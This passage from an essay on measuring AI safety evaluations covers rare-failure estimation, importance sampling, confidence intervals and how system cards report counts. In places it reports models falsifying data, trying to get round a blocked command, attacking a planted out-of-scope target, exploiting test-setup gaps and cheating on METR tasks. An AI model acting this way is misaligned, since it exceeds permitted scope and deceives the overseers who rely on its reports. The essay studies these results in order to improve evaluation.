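The method with balanced errors has lower squared error but clearly higher Itakura–Saito loss. The same happened in the experiments, where splitting had the lower squared error for all three model sizes, but the recombination method had the lower Itakura–Saito loss because it usually overestimated.

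Neither measure works for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling over inputs often gives when it finds no example of the event. Wu and Hilton's adjustment removed the zeros, but only with the help of known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When ε is close to zero, the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally if α = 1.5, and it becomes the Itakura–Saito loss if α = 2. With α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination beat splitting.

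A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but an accidental overestimate is not a safety margin. The recombination method overestimated because it wrongly assumed independence, and the same mistake could produce underestimates on another model. It would be safer to use the less biased method and add an explicit margin based on how far its estimates were from the true rate in cases where that rate is known.

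Even the known rates are uncertain at the bottom of the range. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its estimated rate is nearly half the rate itself.

### Whole behaviours of frontier models

None of these experiments estimates a very low failure rate for a realistic behaviour of a current frontier model. Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as one in a billion, but for precisely defined events in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues studied complete harmful answers, but could check their estimates only down to about one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues used commercial models, now several generations old, and mostly forecast how likely those models were to produce specific sentences. Their largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to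 a billion real ones requires a millionfold extrapolation.

Deciding what counts as a failure becomes harder as failures become rarer. A program can check without error whether a particular token appears, but only a person or an automatic judge can decide whether an answer is dangerous. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would hide a failure rate of 1 in a million. Importance sampling can't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including those it flags wrongly.

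Importance sampling also works less well on long tasks, because it multiplies one correction for every token and small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's correction varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size would be about 37% of the number of answers over 100 tokens, and about 0.0045% over 1,000 tokens. An agent can write far more than 1,000 tokens in a single run. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason step by step before answering. They explain how to extend the formula to conversations but didn't test the extension.

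Forecasting from elicitation probabilities avoids this multiplication, but it needs those probabilities for each task. If an agent fails 1 time in 1,000 on its riskiest test task, measuring that rate even roughly takes several thousand runs of the task. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts easier by changing the agent. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large one that represents deployment, then trains the agent so that the forecast from the small set holds on the large one. The method uses a risk score for each task, so inaccurate scores limit how accurate the forecast can be.

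Importance sampling and activation methods also require access to the inside of the model, which companies rarely give outside testers. Developers have that access, and they can also check a forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries as they arrive. If the forecast maximum for the first 100,000 queries was 2% and the observed maximum is already 20%, the developer can investigate before the next million.

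## What do published safety evaluations report about their own uncertainty?

Most of the calculations so far need only the number of failures, the number of cases, what counted as one case, and whether several cases shared a template, task or scenario. A reader who has these facts, and not just a percentage, can work out an error bar even if the developer didn't publish one.

### Seven results for GPT-6 Astra

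OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports some results with counts and others without. The seven results below show the most and least detailed reporting in the card's text, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind is. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Result | Count in the text | One case is | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
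| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | a task, run once | 0.045% to 0.088% |
| AISI's simulated attacks, internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 | a simulated run | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| The same test, internet access ruled out | 2 of 500 | a simulated run | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Apollo Research's test for falsified data | 17 of 10,000 | a run of one task | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| Getting round a blocked command | none, total not given | a run | unknown |
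| Attacking a planted target | none, total not given | a run | unknown |
| Questions about making biological weapons | 63.33% of 60 correct | a question | 50.7% to 74.4% |

The text gives no interval for any of the seven results, although some of the card's other tables and charts include them. This hardly matters for the first four, because readers can calculate an interval from the counts.

The independence of the cases is harder to judge. Apollo ran a single simulated research task 10,000 times, so the narrow interval applies only to that task. AISI's 499 runs may also share scenarios, and the card's text doesn't give the number of scenarios. If there were ten scenarios with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 3.5 points instead of 1.5.

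AISI's 12% also differs from the 29.2% in the news report discussed earlier. The two figures may count different behaviour or come from different versions of the test. Without matching definitions and counts, a reader can't tell whether they conflict.

Even when an evaluation publishes an interval, readers can't always tell whether it accounts for dependence between samples from the same task. One chart in the card has 95% Wilson intervals for a test of 50 tasks with three samples each, but the caption doesn't state whether the formula used 50 cases or 150. For an observed rate of 20%, the interval would be 11% to 33% with 50 cases and 14% to 27% with 150.

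### Zeros without a denominator

Auto-review is a second model that blocks unsafe commands in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI tested what Astra does after a command is blocked and found no attempts to bypass the block. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 5.8% if the test had 50 runs and 0.3% if it had 1,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the setup in 0.3% of its runs, and a rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many runs, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1%.

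The same method works for a test in which OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the permitted scope. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, which implies at least 75 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on Astra's rate of attacking the planted target is at most 3.9%. But all the runs involved just two planted services, so even a very large number of runs would provide little evidence about a third service.

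The missing total matters a great deal for estimating how often Astra might attack such a target. The comparison with Sol depends on it much less, because a gap between 0% and 55.4% is far too large to be chance with 75 runs each.

OpenAI warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. It expanded the warning six days after publishing the card. The warning is correct, but readers can't use it to quantify the uncertainty in the result.

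Small percentages are also hard to interpret without the underlying counts. In a test using office software, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy that tells it when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% with the policy. The difference is probably due to chance, because the policy is unlikely to cause disruptions, but readers would need the counts to check. OpenAI also describes a worse score on hateful images as "not statistically significant", but readers would need the size of the drop and the test's power to interpret that.

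Verbal summaries are even harder to assess. Anthropic concludes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". A conclusion worded this way could rest on 20 runs or 20,000, so readers have to look for the counts in the detailed results.

### When a scoring decision matters more than the error bar

The biological weapons test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. A high score is a warning sign, and OpenAI compares scores with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, which is consistent with 38 correct answers. But Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also publishes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, in case the model could have answered those questions correctly. That score is 90%, or 54 of 60.

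The Wilson interval for 54 of 60 is 79.9% to 95.3%. To its credit, OpenAI published both scores. The first is clearly below the baseline and the second is probably above it, so the conclusion depends on how 16 refusals are treated rather than on sampling error.

Another test asks 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Astra scored 41.36%, which is impossible in a single pass, since 44 correct answers give 40.74% and 45 give 41.67%. The score is consistent with 134 correct answers out of 324, or three passes. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 45.37%, equivalent to 49 of 108. This is still below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, but the Wilson interval for 49 of 108 is 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold.

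The threshold is uncertain too, and an error bar on Astra's score alone doesn't include that uncertainty. OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores of 19 scientists who took the test. If those 19 were a random sample of such scientists, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile would run from the eighth-best score to the best.

### Older disclosures

Kaur looked for the same basic facts in nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result across them included the exact numbers of both failures and cases. None reported the dependence between cases.

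Her review is preliminary, and she plans to publish the full version separately. The documents she reviewed are also old for a paper from July 2026. Eight date from 2023 and 2024, including the reports on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The newest is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

The Astra card is better at reporting counts. The table above includes four of its results with an exact numerator and denominator, though outside testers produced three of them. Reporting on dependence seems to have changed little.

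### One standard error or 95%?

Readers can misinterpret a published error bar if its label doesn't explain what it covers. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, criticizes AI companies for usually drawing bars of one standard error either side of the score, often without a label. In large samples, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is almost twice as long.

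One-standard-error bars are even less reliable in small samples. With 20 cases and a true failure rate of 5%, they contain the true rate in only 57% of tests.

The mistake is easiest to make when comparing two systems, because readers tend to treat any gap between the bars as proof of a difference. When two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals. A reader who doesn't know which kind the chart uses could mistake a weak result for a strong one, or the reverse.

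In one of Arawjo's examples, Anthropic describes the error bars on a chart only as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". He points out that they could be standard errors or confidence intervals. If the method resamples only the repeated answers to each problem, the bars also don't reflect the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

He proposes labelling every error bar and using 95% intervals by default. He would also replace hard-edged bars with ones that fade out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals, so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a sharp boundary. This would improve charts, but a table of counts would let readers calculate whichever interval they prefer.

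### METR's wide intervals

The only organisation Arawjo found that plotted labelled 95% intervals was METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR records how long human experts take to complete each task in its test suite, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

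METR's interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calculates such intervals with a form of the bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families accounts for the similarity between related tasks, which a simple bootstrap would ignore.

The interval is wide partly because only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of those five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on long tasks would be 23% to 88%. If METR redrew single tasks instead of families, each redraw would typically include between one and ten long tasks.

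Redrawing tasks can't show what would happen on kinds of long task the suite doesn't contain. It also doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape beyond the longest tasks, whether the human times are accurate, or whether the tasks resemble real work.

Resampling also leaves out uncertainty about what counts as success. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. That is a factor of more than 24, whereas the two ends of the interval for Mythos Preview differ by a factor of 6.5. An interval calculated under a single scoring rule can't show this variation, so METR's practice of publishing the estimate under different rules is more informative than a wider interval would be.

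### What NIST recommends

The NIST report on statistical models, AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating before they choose a formula. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the report, criticizes current practice for hidden assumptions, for confusing accuracy on a fixed set of questions with accuracy on all similar questions, and for calculating intervals for the wrong one of the two.

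The report's main proposal is the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that a system fails on a case is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b

Here a describes the system and b describes the case. The values of b follow a normal distribution around zero, so this model is related to the hierarchical models described earlier. NIST fitted such models to the results of 22 AI systems on three ability benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, the intervals for accuracy on similar questions were narrower than those from simple averages but relied on more assumptions.

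The method also shows whether a test needs more runs or more questions. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from one of the benchmarks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the tables task, answers to the same question were more consistent, but scores varied more between questions. Repeating the questions would therefore help less on that task than on the fallacies task.

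According to the summary, NIST considers these models especially suitable when a benchmark is not very large. That advice needs care with only tens of safety cases. Three failures in 60 prompts, for example, give almost no information about how widely b varies, so the assumed distribution will largely determine the interval. The output also needs to be labelled as either the failure rate on a typical prompt or the average rate across prompts. If a is −3 and b has a standard deviation of 2, the system fails 4.7% of the time on a typical prompt but 13% on average, because a few prompts are much more likely than the rest to cause a failure.

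*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) already reports results this way. It fits mixed models to repeated answers on safety benchmarks, gives 95% intervals, and separates its main tests from exploratory ones. Developers don't have to do the same. NIST's companion draft on running and reporting benchmarks, AI 800-2, contains only voluntary practices, as Princeton researchers note in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

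### A short report for one test

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm. She believes developers already have all the data needed to fill it in, but that seems too optimistic. One entry is how often the test procedure would find a failure in a safe model. Another is how far the prompts differ from every part of real use, including real attacks, and she knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

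A shorter version would still allow readers to do most of the calculations in earlier sections. Here it is for an invented test in which a chatbot receives requests for help with fraud:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Failure rate on fraud requests of the kind our staff write, not on real traffic |
| Cases | 120 prompts, from 24 templates with 5 prompts each |
| Runs | One answer per prompt, at the released temperature setting |
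| Failures | 6 of 120 (5%): three in one template, one in each of three others |
| Labels | One expert. A second rechecked the 6 failures and 54 random passes, and disagreed about one failure |
| 95% interval | 2.3% to 10.5% (Wilson) if prompts are independent, about 1.8% to 13.2% after allowing for templates |
| Comparison | Old version failed on 13 of the same prompts. Only the old version failed on 10, only the new one on 3 (p = 0.09, ignoring templates) |
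| Fixed in advance | Prompts, definition of failure, comparison with the old version |
| Not covered | Other languages, long conversations, repeated attempts by an attacker |

The wider interval uses the clustered standard error, which is 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for independent prompts. This gives an effective sample size of about 65, which is used in the Wilson formula to calculate the limits in the table. The method is approximate, but better than ignoring the templates. The table lists the failures by template, so readers can apply a different method if they prefer.

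The observed failure rate fell from 10.8% to 5%, but the test doesn't clearly show an improvement. The developer also can't claim from these entries that the true rate is below 5%, or even below 10%.

Producing such a report takes little extra work once the results are in a spreadsheet. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free tool by Arawjo and others that takes a table with one row per result and calculates intervals and comparisons with four lines of code. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the outputs and code as well, so that others can rescore the answers under different criteria. If the answers are dangerous, a developer may have to restrict access to trusted reviewers, but can still publish the verdict for every case.

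### Is this worthwhile if the prompts are unrepresentative?

A critic could object that this precision is irrelevant if the prompts don't resemble real use. The interval would then describe the wrong population of prompts, and reporting it to one decimal place may make a poor test look more trustworthy than it is.

Kaur makes the argument mathematically. If a system fails only on one kind of prompt, and that kind is extremely rare in the test but makes up almost all of real use, the test could easily find no failures even though the system fails nearly every time in practice. Without an assumption about how the test prompts relate to those in real use, no number of clean test cases puts an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

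She is right about that, which is why the first row of the template matters as much as the interval. But the developer can state an assumption that no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. The real failure rate is then at most w times the rate in the test. If w is 10, the upper limit of 0.57% from 520 prompts with no failures becomes 5.7% for real use. Critics who think w should be 50 can recalculate the limit. If the test leaves out a kind of prompt that occurs in real use, w has no finite value and the calculation gives no limit.

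The objection is also weaker when two versions of a model are compared. Developers use difficult prompts to check whether a new version behaves better, and they need an error bar to tell whether a fall from 13 failures to 6 could be chance. Unrepresentative prompts limit how far the improvement generalizes, but they don't reduce the chance variation.
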